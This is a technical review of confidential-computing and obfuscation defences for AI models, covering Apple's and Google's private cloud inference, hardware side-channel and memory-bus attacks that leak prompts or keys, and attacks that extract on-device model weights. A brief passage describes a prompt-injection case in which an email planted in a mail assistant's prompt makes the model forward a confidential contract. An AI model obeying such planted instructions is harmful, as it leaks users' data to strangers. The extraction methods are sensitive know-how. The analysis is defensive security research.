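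Apple has less control over the hardware in its 2026 expansion of Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. Any component that could leak user data if compromised must also have its software attested through at least two independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) concludes that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA and Google could not break this verification. That seems right for a stolen signing key, but a second signature would not help if a flaw in one vendor's chip exposed the memory of a machine running the approved software.

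Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) adds that Apple keeps attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, away from outside input. An attacker who breaks into the program that reads users' requests would still need another way to reach the keys. The Google Cloud version was to gain its protections gradually during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them.

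Google's own service, Private AI Compute, relies more heavily on an internal system to control access to data. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) at the security company NCC Group reviewed the service for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. The phone encrypts data with a public key built into its software or configuration, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts the data for a front-end server only if the server presents a token from Borg Prime, which schedules work across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

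The phone therefore trusts a check that Google makes internally. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) claims that not even Google can access the data. Anderson and colleagues disagree. They found that the system strongly protects data against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could make Borg Prime approve a modified server that copied users' data elsewhere. They consider this power unavoidable because Google also builds the TPUs, the accelerators that process the data in plaintext.

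Their argument is convincing about the hardware, since users would find it very hard to rule out a hidden channel in a TPU, but it is less convincing about the software. If phones checked reports against a public log, as Apple's devices do, Google would have to list the modified server's software or find another way around the check. Google published hashes of its server software in 2025, but outside auditors still needed access to its internal systems to verify them. The company planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and said third parties would be able to examine the approved binaries.

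| | Apple's own servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Apple silicon | Intel TDX, NVIDIA accelerators, Google's Titan security chip | AMD SEV-SNP, Google TPUs |
| What the user's device accepts | Servers whose measurements are in the public log | Software that Apple has approved | Servers able to use a key that Google controls |
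| What outsiders can examine | Binaries and some source | Binaries and live research servers, as announced | Published hashes; more with Google's permission |

The NCC Group review took 100 person-days and produced 11 findings, none rated above medium. Two of the three medium findings could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory, and the third concerned linking users to their requests through timing. The reviewers did not assess the AMD-based confidential computing platform or the phone apps. Their report is good evidence about how Google connects its servers, but offers little evidence about the isolation that attestation depends on.

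Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. As in Apple's design, the phone compares the server's measurements with a public record before sending messages. A third party keeps that record, which makes it harder for Meta to change it on its own.

Anthropic has published design work but has not released a comparable consumer service. *Confidential Inference Systems*, which the security company Pattern Labs produced with Anthropic in 2025, covers how to protect both users' prompts and model weights. The two goals call for different approval lists, because a user wants to exclude software that keeps prompts, while the model's owner mainly wants to exclude software that could copy the weights.

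### Protecting weights in practice

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends confidential computing to protect weights while they are in use, but describes it as harder to implement than its other priority measures. Those include keeping copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use the model. The report also recommends programmes against insider threats, several layers of defence, and tests by outside teams that imitate capable attackers.

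With attestation, anyone who can edit the key server's list of approved measurements can authorise a program that exports the weights. The hardware will report that program's measurement accurately, so the program will receive the keys. The company should therefore require more than one person to approve a change to the list, and it should examine the inference program for any way the weights could leave. Otherwise, one of its own engineers could take the weights even if they are protected from the cloud provider.

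The clearest large deployments in 2026, Apple's and Google's, protect users' data. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries in the Recorder app among the features that use the system. There is less public evidence that developers protect their weights from a cloud provider this way, since Cohere and CoreWeave have mostly announced plans. The hypothetical company can rent suitable hardware, but it would still have to maintain its own approval list and confirm that its provider's combined check of processor and accelerator works.

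## How confidential computing has been broken, and what it leaves exposed

The company's key server accepts an attestation report because only a genuine processor should hold a key that can sign one. In autumn 2025, researchers extracted such a key from an up-to-date Intel server without breaking the encryption, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### Watching encrypted memory

A processor with TDX or SEV-SNP encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. Someone who opens the server can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to observe the encrypted data. Researchers published three such attacks within weeks of each other. WireTap records the traffic, and Battering RAM can also redirect it. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), both work only on processors with DDR4 memory. The third attack,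 TEE.fail, works on DDR5, the newer type that the latest protected servers use.

All three exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write the scheme as:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a)

Here v is the value, a is its address in memory, and c is the resulting ciphertext. T turns the address into a mask, P encrypts with the secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so equal values at the same address always give equal ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. With made-up numbers, three writes to one address might look like this:

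| Write | Value | Ciphertext on the memory bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | ffff | 93a5 |
| 3 | 0000 | 7c1e |

An observer who cannot decrypt the values still learns that the first and third are the same. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave up the stronger scheme to support a terabyte on servers.

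Repeated values can reveal a signing key. To compute a signature, a program works through a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a table it has just filled. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of every entry and recognised which ones the program later fetched, which revealed the secret bits. They obtained an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

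Earlier work had estimated that the equipment cost around $170,000, which made the attack seem impractical outside a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. That would be a serious obstacle for someone who broke into the building, but a cloud provider already has this control.

The attack worked on processors from both major makers. On fifth-generation Intel Xeons, the researchers recovered the key that certifies a processor's attestation keys. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from the encryption library OpenSSL, running inside a confidential virtual machine. Zen 5 has a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read the ciphertext from the memory bus.

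With the Intel key, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no protection, so a dishonest cloud provider would need to attack only one processor. It could then use an ordinary server to run a program that copies the company's weights, and send the key server a forged report listing the approved measurements. The key server checks for revoked certificates, but Intel can revoke the stolen key's certificate only after learning of the theft.

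The researchers also presented a valid NVIDIA report from an accelerator in another computer as if it came from their own. They ran a notebook service and a language-model front end without hardware protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. The accelerator's signature was genuine, but the processor report was forged, so it could not show which accelerator the software was using.

Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not stop attackers from extracting other keys directly from an enclave. Secret Network, a blockchain that hides the contents of its transactions, keeps a shared master key in SGX enclaves. Chuang and colleagues obtained that master key by extracting another key from a node's enclave, without attacking the attestation system. A provider might likewise try to extract the key to the company's weights after the key server has properly released it.

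### Physical access and the cloud operator

Intel and AMD replied that these attacks are out of scope. They designed server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. Chuang and colleagues write that users must therefore trust their cloud provider.

Many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the cloud provider. The security blog Unmitigated Risk says that cloud providers have physical access to every server they operate, and Schneier on Security argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

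Excluding physical attacks makes sense as engineering. Hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks keep keys, can erase their secrets when someone opens or drills into the case. But a general-purpose server needs memory modules that technicians can replace, and its processor cannot check who is replacing them. The exclusion still conflicts with the marketing, because a vendor that relies on the operator to prevent physical attacks has no basis for telling buyers that the operator cannot reach their data.

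Confidential computing still gives the company useful protection against one dishonest employee or a remote intruder, but much less against the provider itself. An administrator working remotely cannot install an interposer. A technician could, but would also need to control the host software and avoid notice in a guarded building. The provider as an organisation could install the interposer and control the host software, whether for its own benefit or because a government had ordered it to.

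The risk is greater for networks that let strangers supply the hardware. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that users need not trust the machines' operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users for profit without being detected.

Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update, the usual way to repair a chip after sale. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security quotes a proposed software stopgap, in which a program would store a 64-bit counter alongside every 64 bits of data before encryption, so that equal values no longer produce equal ciphertext. This would double the memory needed for the data, and developers would have to change the programs that handle secrets.

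Some blockchain services now check instead that a processor is in a recognised cloud data centre. A stricter version accepts only specific processors known to be in secure places. Either measure would stop someone with a forged report and a server at home, but both again require trusting whoever runs the building. Apple's photographs of server components and its outside observer give some evidence of how the hardware was handled, but Apple cannot easily demand the same from a provider whose machines it rents.

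### Recovering prompts without opening the server

A hostile provider may not need physical access to read customers' prompts. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used software running on the host to recover prompts from Intel confidential virtual machines.

Hornetz and colleagues attacked the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. Each lookup accesses particular places in memory. The host cannot read what is stored there, but it manages the virtual machine's memory and shares the processor's caches with the virtual machine. The researchers used this control and the shared caches to find out which 64-byte pieces of memory the tokenizer had accessed. The vocabularies of models such as Llama are public, so an attacker who knows where each entry is in memory can translate the sequence of accesses back into text.

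The attacker first sends its own prompts to locate the table entries, which took about six hours for Llama 3.2, with its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The attacker then needs to observe each customer's prompt only once. These locations stay valid until the inference program restarts.

Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 questions and on 500 fictitious personal profiles. They measured how closely the recovered questions matched the originals with this formula:

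similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Two wrong characters in a 40-character question would give a similarity of 95%.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
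| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles revealing complete card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles revealing the US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Unmitigated Risk describes this as reconstructing prompts "word-for-word", which is true of 57% of the Llama questions and 63% of the Gemma questions. Another language model cleaned up the recovered questions before scoring, but not the profiles, so the profile results are stronger evidence that the attack exposes sensitive details. Customers would hardly notice the attack, because tokenizing a question during it took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 for Gemma.

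The victim program ran in a virtual machine with a single processor core, so the attack may work less well on a busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once. NVIDIA's confidential mode would not stop the attack, because tokenization normally happens on the processor before the accelerator receives anything. The company trained its own model, but if it used a public model's vocabulary, as many developers do, the attack could expose its customers' mail. A private vocabulary would prevent the attack in its published form.

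*TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's reply that software inside the TEE can prevent such leaks if developers follow its side-channel guidance. Hornetz and colleagues tested one such defence, a lookup table with the same memory-access pattern for every token. It was between 53 and 369 times slower than an ordinary table, but a lookup still took only microseconds. At 10 microseconds a token, a 10,000-token email thread would take a tenth of a second, which is easily fast enough for a mail assistant. *OTRO* (2026) proposes another tokenizer based on the same principle.

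Intel is therefore right that software can stop this attack. But its threat model for TDX excludes side channels in shared processor hardware, so each developer has to find and fix them. A company that repaired its tokenizer would still have to examine every other program that handles secrets. The attack depends on the host's ability to temporarily block access to memory pages, and Hornetz and colleagues suggest that future processors should let a virtual machine's owner prevent this. They notified Intel and several AI companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in November 2025.

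Intel has tried to close other side channels, with mixed results. In single-stepping, the host interrupts a virtual machine after every instruction and observes what has changed. Intel released a defence that stopped all known versions of this attack, but *TDXploit* (2025) exploited a flaw in the defence and single-stepped with more than 99.99% accuracy, which is higher than without the defence. Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw.

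The attack in *Telescope* reads processor performance counters to bypass another TDX defence and leaks protected memory at 52.6 bits a second. At that rate, the company's 16-gigabyte weights file would take about 77 years to leak, but the provider already stores an encrypted copy and needs only the key. A 256-bit key would take about five seconds to leak if the attacker knew where it was in memory.

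Unmitigated Risk lists two further attacks from early 2026. StackWarp exploits a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 that lets the host change a protected virtual machine's stack pointer, which tells a program where to find its current working data. The host can therefore interfere with the program, not just observe it. In the other attack, Mark Ermolov extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. Intel cannot replace that key because it is fused into the hardware. Nobody has demonstrated the same extraction on a current server processor.

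### Rebuilding a model from ciphertext

Repeated ciphertext can also reveal information about a model's weights. Yuan and colleagues found that a neural network running inside a TEE keeps overwriting intermediate results that depend on the weights. The host can record when two successive writes to the same address produce identical ciphertext.

These records contain too little information to recover each weight, and a few wrong weights among millions can make a model useless. Yuan and colleagues therefore looked for different weights that would do the same job. They trained a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network.

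To train the hypernetwork, the researchers used data of the same general kind as the victim model's, such as photographs, but showing different things. They trained ordinary models to tell pairs of categories apart and recorded the ciphertext repeats as each model ran. The hypernetwork learned to turn such a record into weights for a simple substitute model that could solve the same task. The attacker then feeds the hypernetwork a record from the victim. The attacker doesn't need to query the victim or know its architecture.

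One run of the victim is enough for a two-category task. For ten categories, the attacker needs at least ten runs and builds a separate substitute for each category. The hypernetwork can also produce several substitutes from the same record, which then vote on the answer. The results for one type of image-recognition network, ResNet, show how much this helps:

| Task | Substitutes voting | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
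|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 categories | 1 | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Chest X-rays, 2 categories | 1 | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Small photographs, 2 categories | 1 | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| Larger photographs, 10 categories | 1 | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| Larger photographs, 10 categories | 21 | 90–95% | 91–94% |

The range of 77 to 97% in Yuan and colleagues' summary leaves out the 68 to 73% that a single simple substitute model achieved on a task with ten categories. Guessing would be right only 10% of the time on that task, though, and voting among several substitutes nearly matched the victim model.

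The evidence is weaker for a large language model. The researchers attacked image classifiers and a stock-price predictor. For the transformers, the type of network behind language models, they protected and recovered only the attention layers. For the other models, they simulated the recordings because an existing attack tool did not work with AMD's current firmware. The hypernetwork also needs a separate output for every weight, so recovering the company's eight billion weights would be extremely demanding. The company's model also keeps its intermediate results in the accelerator's own memory, where neither the hypervisor nor an interposer on the processor's memory bus can see them.

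*CipherSteal* (2025) used the same kind of repetition in the ciphertext to recover a protected network's inputs. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered a network's weights from partial records of which memory a protected program accessed.

TEEs prevent the simplest attack, in which an administrator copies decrypted memory, and the attacks that do work take far more skill. But OWASP goes too far in saying that TEEs can be "highly effective" against side channels as well. Intel excludes side channels from its threat model, and TDXRay recovered most of the text it targeted on current processors. Side channels matter more with a TEE, because without one a provider can read memory directly and doesn't need them. Unmitigated Risk describes the technology better, as a significant improvement against curious administrators but only "a partial mitigation" against well-resourced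 attackers.

### Message size and timing

Someone who controls neither the server nor its software can still learn something about an encrypted conversation. Chatbots often stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider or anyone else who can observe the traffic can still see the size and timing of the messages.

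Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 language models in *Whisper Leak* to see whether these patterns reveal a prompt's topic. According to Security Affairs' *AI chat privacy at risk*, they generated 100 prompts about the legality of money laundering and more than 11,000 on other subjects. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering prompts from the size and timing of the encrypted replies.

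McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that are correct. They also report high precision when only one conversation in about 10,000 is on the target topic. This is hard because a classifier that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. However, their set of unrelated prompts is too small to test that ratio thoroughly, so the precision result is best read as a projection.

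Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) builds on earlier traffic attacks. It describes 2024 work by Weiss and colleagues, who inferred the length of each token from the size of encrypted messages and could often reconstruct the reply. Carlini and Nasr, also in 2024, used timing differences caused by techniques that speed up inference. Whisper Leak recovers only the topic, but that could be enough to harm someone who asks about a forbidden political subject.

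CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports tests of three defences:

- Random padding changes the size of each message. It lowered the classifiers' score by about 4.5 percentage points, so a classifier that started at 98% would still be very accurate.
- Batching sends several tokens together. It worked well for some models but did little for others, including GPT-4o-mini.
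- Injecting fake messages made the attack less effective but used up to three times as much bandwidth.

No defence stopped the attack completely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed countermeasures by the time of CyberInsider's report.

Running the model in a TEE does not change what an outside observer sees. Unlike a chatbot's users, the mail assistant's customers don't need to watch a reply appear word by word, so the company can wait until the reply is finished, pad it to one of a few standard lengths and send it as one message. This would hide the pattern from anyone watching the network, but the cloud provider could still count and time the encrypted transfers between the accelerator and the virtual machine. Those transfers normally happen once per token, so the provider could learn roughly how long the reply was before padding.

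### Data that approved software sends out

Approved software can also leak data by accident while its attestation report stays valid. If the inference program sends failed requests to an outside monitoring service for debugging, the customer's mail leaves the protected machine in readable form. To prevent this, the company has to check the software's logs, crash reports and backups, and remove the paths that could carry customer data out of the machine.

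The TEE can encrypt the model's output on its way to the recipient but cannot determine whether that person should have it. If the application mistakenly puts one customer's mail into another customer's prompt, the model may quote it in a reply, and the TEE will encrypt that reply and send it to the wrong person.

Prompt injection works the same way inside a TEE as outside it. Suppose a stranger e-mails one of the company's customers instructions to forward a confidential contract, and the company's software adds the e-mail to the prompt. If the model follows the instructions, it produces a request to send the contract to the stranger. The approved software carries out the request because sending mail is one of its normal functions. The processor's measurements don't change, since they cover the software and the e-mail is only data. The hardware protections all work as designed, and the cloud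 provider sees neither the e-mail nor the contract. The stranger still receives the contract because the attack doesn't need access to the machine's memory or keys.

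## Obfuscating a model stored on a user's device

Once a customer installs the phone app, the company no longer controls that copy of its smaller model. Obfuscation is meant to make the copy harder to understand or reuse.

### How people take models out of apps

An app that runs a model on the device usually contains a model file and a software library. The file stores the network's weights, its layers and the connections between them. The library contains the code for each type of layer. Someone who wants the model can download the app, unpack it with a free tool and look for the file extensions that common AI frameworks use. If the file is encrypted, they can wait until the app decrypts it and copy it from memory. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, describes tools that automate both methods.

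Someone who copies the weights can use them to attack the model as well as to sell a rival app. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer, and an attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes work best.

The best-known count of exposed models is now dated. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) analysed 46,753 Android apps from the Chinese and US markets. Of the apps that ran machine learning on the phone, 41% did not protect their models. Many of the others had weak protection, such as reusing the same encrypted model in several apps. The researchers recovered even encrypted models with simple analysis.

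A newer figure gives only indirect evidence. Huang and colleagues report that THEMIS, a tool that adds a hidden ownership mark to a model already inside an app, succeeded on 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%). THEMIS has to read and rewrite a model to mark it, so a capable attacker could have done the same to most of these models. But some of the 327 apps may have had protection that THEMIS overcame, so the figure is not a count of unprotected apps.

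### Five changes to a small network

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that disguises the model file and builds a matching library. It works on models for TensorFlow Lite, a widely used framework for running AI on phones.

A toy network with three layers shows what the tool does. Layer 1 takes two numbers, a and b, and calculates a + 2b and a − 4b. Layer 2 is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Layer 3 multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 3, then adds the two results and 1. If a is 3 and b is 1, layer 1 gives 5 and −1, layer 2 gives 5 and 0, and layer 3 gives 11.

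ModelObfuscator makes five changes:

- Renaming gives every layer a random name, even if two layers are of the same type. The tool copies the library code for that type and files it under the new name.
- Parameter encapsulation moves the weights from the model file into the library code for each layer.
- Neural structure obfuscation changes the output sizes listed in the file. The new library ignores these false sizes.
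- Shortcut injection adds false connections. In the toy network, the file might list layer 1 as a direct input to layer 3, but the code for layer 3 would ignore that input.
- Extra-layer injection adds decoy layers, whose output the real layers also ignore.

Someone who opens the toy network's file with a parser, a program that lists its contents, would find this:

| Layer | Original file | Obfuscated file |
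|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully connected; weights 1, 2, 1, −4; two outputs | "Kovzan"; no weights; seven outputs |
| 2 | ReLU; input from layer 1; two outputs | "Ptelif"; input from layer 1; four outputs |
| Decoy | Absent | "Qumrab"; input from layer 1; five outputs |
| 3 | Fully connected; weights 2, 3 and added constant 1; input from layer 2; one output | "Wisdor"; no weights; input from layers 1 and 2 and the decoy; nine outputs |

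The answer is still 11, because the library does the same arithmetic as before. Zhou and colleagues ran ten real models on 1,000 random inputs and found no difference in output.

Obfuscating the models with 20 shortcuts and 20 decoy layers made inference take about 1% longer and use 20% more memory. In the largest configuration, the apps grew by 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes, mainly because renaming gives each layer its own copy of the code. All ten models processed images, and the largest file was about 66 megabytes. A language model for business correspondence would probably be much larger, so the company can't infer much about its own overhead from these results.

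Zhou and colleagues also tested whether existing tools could still extract the models. Before obfuscation, three programs that convert models to other formats succeeded on ten, nine and nine of the ten models. A file parser extracted all ten, and a program that searches the internet for similar public models found a match for eight. After all five changes, none of the tools succeeded on any of the ten models.

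This evidence is weaker than it seems. Renaming alone stopped the converters and the parser, even though it leaves the weights in the file. These tools evidently failed because they did not recognise the new layer names, and somebody could write a tool that does not rely on them. The search for similar public models is a better test. Moving the weights into the library reduced its matches from eight to two, and the other changes had no effect on their own. Only all five changes together reduced the matches to zero.

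The weights are still on the phone, inside the compiled library. Zhou and colleagues also recommend obfuscating the library's code, but accept that a person could still work out the model with enough manual effort.

### Replacing the model file with code

A disguised model file is still easy to find. In *Model-less Is the Best Model*, Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2024) ran a keyword search on apps containing eleven obfuscated models and found all eleven. Their tool, CustomDLCoder, therefore replaces the model file with a generated program.

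The TensorFlow Lite library contains several versions of the code for each layer, written for different processors and number formats. CustomDLCoder reads the model and selects the version that fits the target phone, then adds the weights and settings. A few settings depend on the phone and are not in the model file, so the tool tries values until the program's outputs match the original model's on 100 random inputs. It then compiles the result. For the toy network, the app would contain a short program that does the three calculations, with no list of layers to read.

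The keyword search found none of the eleven models after this conversion, and the format converters had no file to open. The programs were also faster because they no longer had to interpret a description of the model. On a Xiaomi phone, average inference time fell by 24.3% and memory use by 36.0%, although one model became slightly slower. The eleven included GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which ran 26% faster. This makes CustomDLCoder a more promising choice for the company's app than a tool tested only on image models.

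Compiled code can still reveal a model. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, an attack that recovers layers and weights from programs compiled with TVM and rebuilds models that an attacker can train further. CustomDLCoder's code differs from TVM's, so REDLC might not work on it unchanged. But a program generated by CustomDLCoder must still contain the original model's weights and use them in the same calculation.

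### Watching the model run

In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked obfuscated models by observing them as they ran. Mingyi Zhou was also lead author on ModelObfuscator and CustomDLCoder, so much of the evidence for and against these tools comes from one research group.

Their attack, DLModelExplorer, works because the library must have the true weights when it calculates a layer. It follows each random name to the matching library code and records the weights as that code loads them. For the toy network, it would record 1, 2, 1 and −4 for layer 1, regardless of the values in the file.

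The attack then looks for decoys by making one layer at a time pass its input through unchanged. Doing this to the toy network's decoy leaves the answer at 11, so the layer is a decoy, while doing it to layer 1 changes the answer to 10, so that layer is real. Finally, the attack identifies each real layer's type by comparing its inputs and outputs with those of known types. The whole process took between 5 and 20 minutes per model and recovered 98.76% of the weights.

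The group designed DynaMO to counter this attack. It changes the weights themselves and corrects the result in a later layer. In the toy network, it could halve the weights of layer 1, which would then give 2.5 and −0.5. Layer 2 would turn these into 2.5 and 0. An added layer would double them to 5 and 0, and layer 3 would give 11 as before. An observer of layer 1 would record 0.5, 1, 0.5 and −2. The added layer also looks real, because bypassing it changes the answer to 6. DynaMO chooses the pairs of layers and the scaling factors at random.

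Zhou and colleagues ran the same attack on ten models with and without this coupling:

| What DLModelExplorer got right | Earlier obfuscation | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Whether a layer was real or added | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Type of layer | 98.39% | 57.60% |

Inference on a phone took about 1% longer than for the original models, and memory use rose by 28%.

The fall to 52.52% may understate how much of each model a thief could use, because the test counted weights as recovered only if they closely matched the originals. In the toy example, none of layer 1's weights would count as recovered, but a thief who copied them along with the added layer would have a network that still gives 11. DynaMO also multiplies all the weights in a layer by the same number, so their proportions stay the same. An attacker who suspected that the company had started from a public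 model could compare those proportions with the public weights.

The test also used an attack designed for older tools. An adaptive attack, which is designed against the defence being tested, would look for scaled pairs of layers. DynaMO makes the existing attack much less accurate, but the test does not show how long DynaMO would resist an attacker who knows how it works.

Some attackers do not need to read the model's weights. Huang and colleagues describe attacks that infer a model's structure from its power use or its effects on the processor's cache. Zhou and colleagues did not test DynaMO against such side-channel attacks and say it may not stop them, because an obfuscated model uses resources in much the same way as the original. DeMistify, another tool in the survey, finds the parts of an app that run its model and reuses them, which lets a thief use the obfuscated model without understanding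 it.

Huang and colleagues identify the common cause as the need to preserve the original model's predictions, which requires the hidden parts to be combined whenever the model runs. Some newer designs keep a few of those parts in a trusted execution environment on the phone, so they lose the advantage of working on any device.

### Giving each phone a different model

If every customer has the same model, an attacker can prepare an adversarial example on one phone and use it against all the others. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on attacking and defending models on users' devices. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers.

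*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool called VeilNN that addresses this gap by giving each user a model with a different structure and slightly different weights. VeilNN first adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel. In the toy network, two new neurons could each output 4, and layer 3 could multiply one by 5 and the other by −5, so together they add nothing to the answer. VeilNN also splits, merges and adds layers.

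Unlike the other tools, VeilNN then deliberately changes the model's answers slightly. The toy network might give 10.9 on one phone and 11.1 on another. In a model that sorts images into categories, these changes move the boundaries between them, so an adversarial example that barely crosses a boundary on one phone may not cross it on another.

Zhang and colleagues compared VeilNN with ModelObfuscator, CustomDLCoder and TVM. They found that the other three tools hinder extraction to varying degrees but do not stop adversarial examples from carrying over to other phones. This is expected because those tools try to keep the model's answers the same. The comparison omits DynaMO, which was designed to resist run-time observation, so it doesn't show whether VeilNN hides weights better than DynaMO does.

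With VeilNN, 49.19% of adversarial examples failed on other phones, averaged over five attack methods. If the attacker had only one phone's model, 45.51% of examples succeeded, but 80.03% succeeded if the attacker had the original model from which VeilNN made the copies. An attacker might reconstruct the original by comparing models from several phones, and Zhang and colleagues vary the layers partly to prevent this.

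The simplest alternative is to train a separate model for each phone, which is expensive. Against the weakest attacks, VeilNN stopped 56.92% of examples and retraining stopped 44.29%. Against the strongest, VeilNN had only a small lead, stopping 35.29% compared with 29.83% for retraining. VeilNN's changes reduced accuracy by an average of 3.29% at the recommended settings.

All of these tests used image classifiers, so VeilNN has not been tested on a language model like the company's. The company would also have to produce and deliver a separate model for each customer. VeilNN would do little to prevent copying, because a thief who takes the model from a single phone gets one that works almost as well as the original.

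### What theory rules out

Cryptographers have studied whether a perfect obfuscator could exist for programs in general. Their strictest standard, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that anything someone can efficiently learn from the disguised program could also be learned by sending it inputs and reading the outputs.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can meet this standard for every program. Their argument uses two programs that share two long secret numbers. Program C returns the second secret if its input is the first secret, and 0 for any other input. Program D takes another program as input and runs it on the first secret. It returns 1 if the result is the second secret, and 0 otherwise.

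Someone who can only send inputs to C has almost no chance of guessing the first secret, so C seems to return zero every time. D seems to do the same, because this person has no program that passes its test. But someone who has C's code can give it to D, which will return 1. This works however well an obfuscator has disguised C, because the disguised version must still give the same answers. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program whose code always reveals information that can't be learned from its answers.

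The proof rules out a universal obfuscator, but it relies on programs built specifically for the proof, so it does not show that every neural network must reveal its weights. Even an obfuscator that met the standard would let a thief run the model and collect its answers.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of them was obfuscated. For example, halving the toy network's layer 1 weights and doubling its layer 3 weights produces a second network with the same size and the same outputs. Indistinguishability obfuscation would hide which version the company had trained, but it is not guaranteed to hide anything the two versions have in common, such as the proportions between the weights in a layer.

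Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) how to achieve this weaker standard using assumptions that cryptographers consider plausible. Known methods are still far too slow to run a language model on a phone.

The company can't use either result to estimate how long a practical tool would delay a thief. The impossibility proof shows that some programs must leak information, but not how many hours an engineer would need to extract a particular model. ModelObfuscator, CustomDLCoder, DynaMO and VeilNN do not claim to meet the guarantee that indistinguishability obfuscation offers. A tool without a security proof might delay a thief for months, or fail as soon as someone examines it closely.

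DLModelExplorer took 5 to 20 minutes per model, which is the most useful measurement of that delay, but this excludes the time the researchers spent building the attack. That work is the main obstacle for the first attacker, who can then reuse the software on other apps with the same protection. So the company can't assume its model will be safe for as long as the first attack took to develop.

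## Splitting an obfuscated model between protected and ordinary hardware

DLModelExplorer recovered disguised weights because the phone has to use the true ones whenever it runs the model. Running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the phone would keep the customer from seeing the true weights. But a phone's TEE often has only about 128 megabytes of protected memory, and it normally cannot use the accelerator. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that running a language model entirely in a TEE took 112 times as long as normal.

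Partitioned inference is a compromise between running a model entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and running it entirely on ordinary hardware. The TEE disguises the weights and sends them to an ordinary accelerator, which does the heavy computation. The TEE keeps the secret needed to recover the correct output from the accelerator's result. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), this has become the mainstream approach. Its security depends on the disguise, because the device's owner can read everything on the accelerator.

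### Correcting the accelerator's answer

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by an input x to get an output y. Suppose the TEE reorders the rows of W with a secret permutation P, then multiplies each row by a secret factor. If D is the matrix of those factors, the accelerator receives:

W' = DPW

It calculates W'x and returns the result. The TEE undoes D by dividing by the factors, then undoes P by restoring the order.

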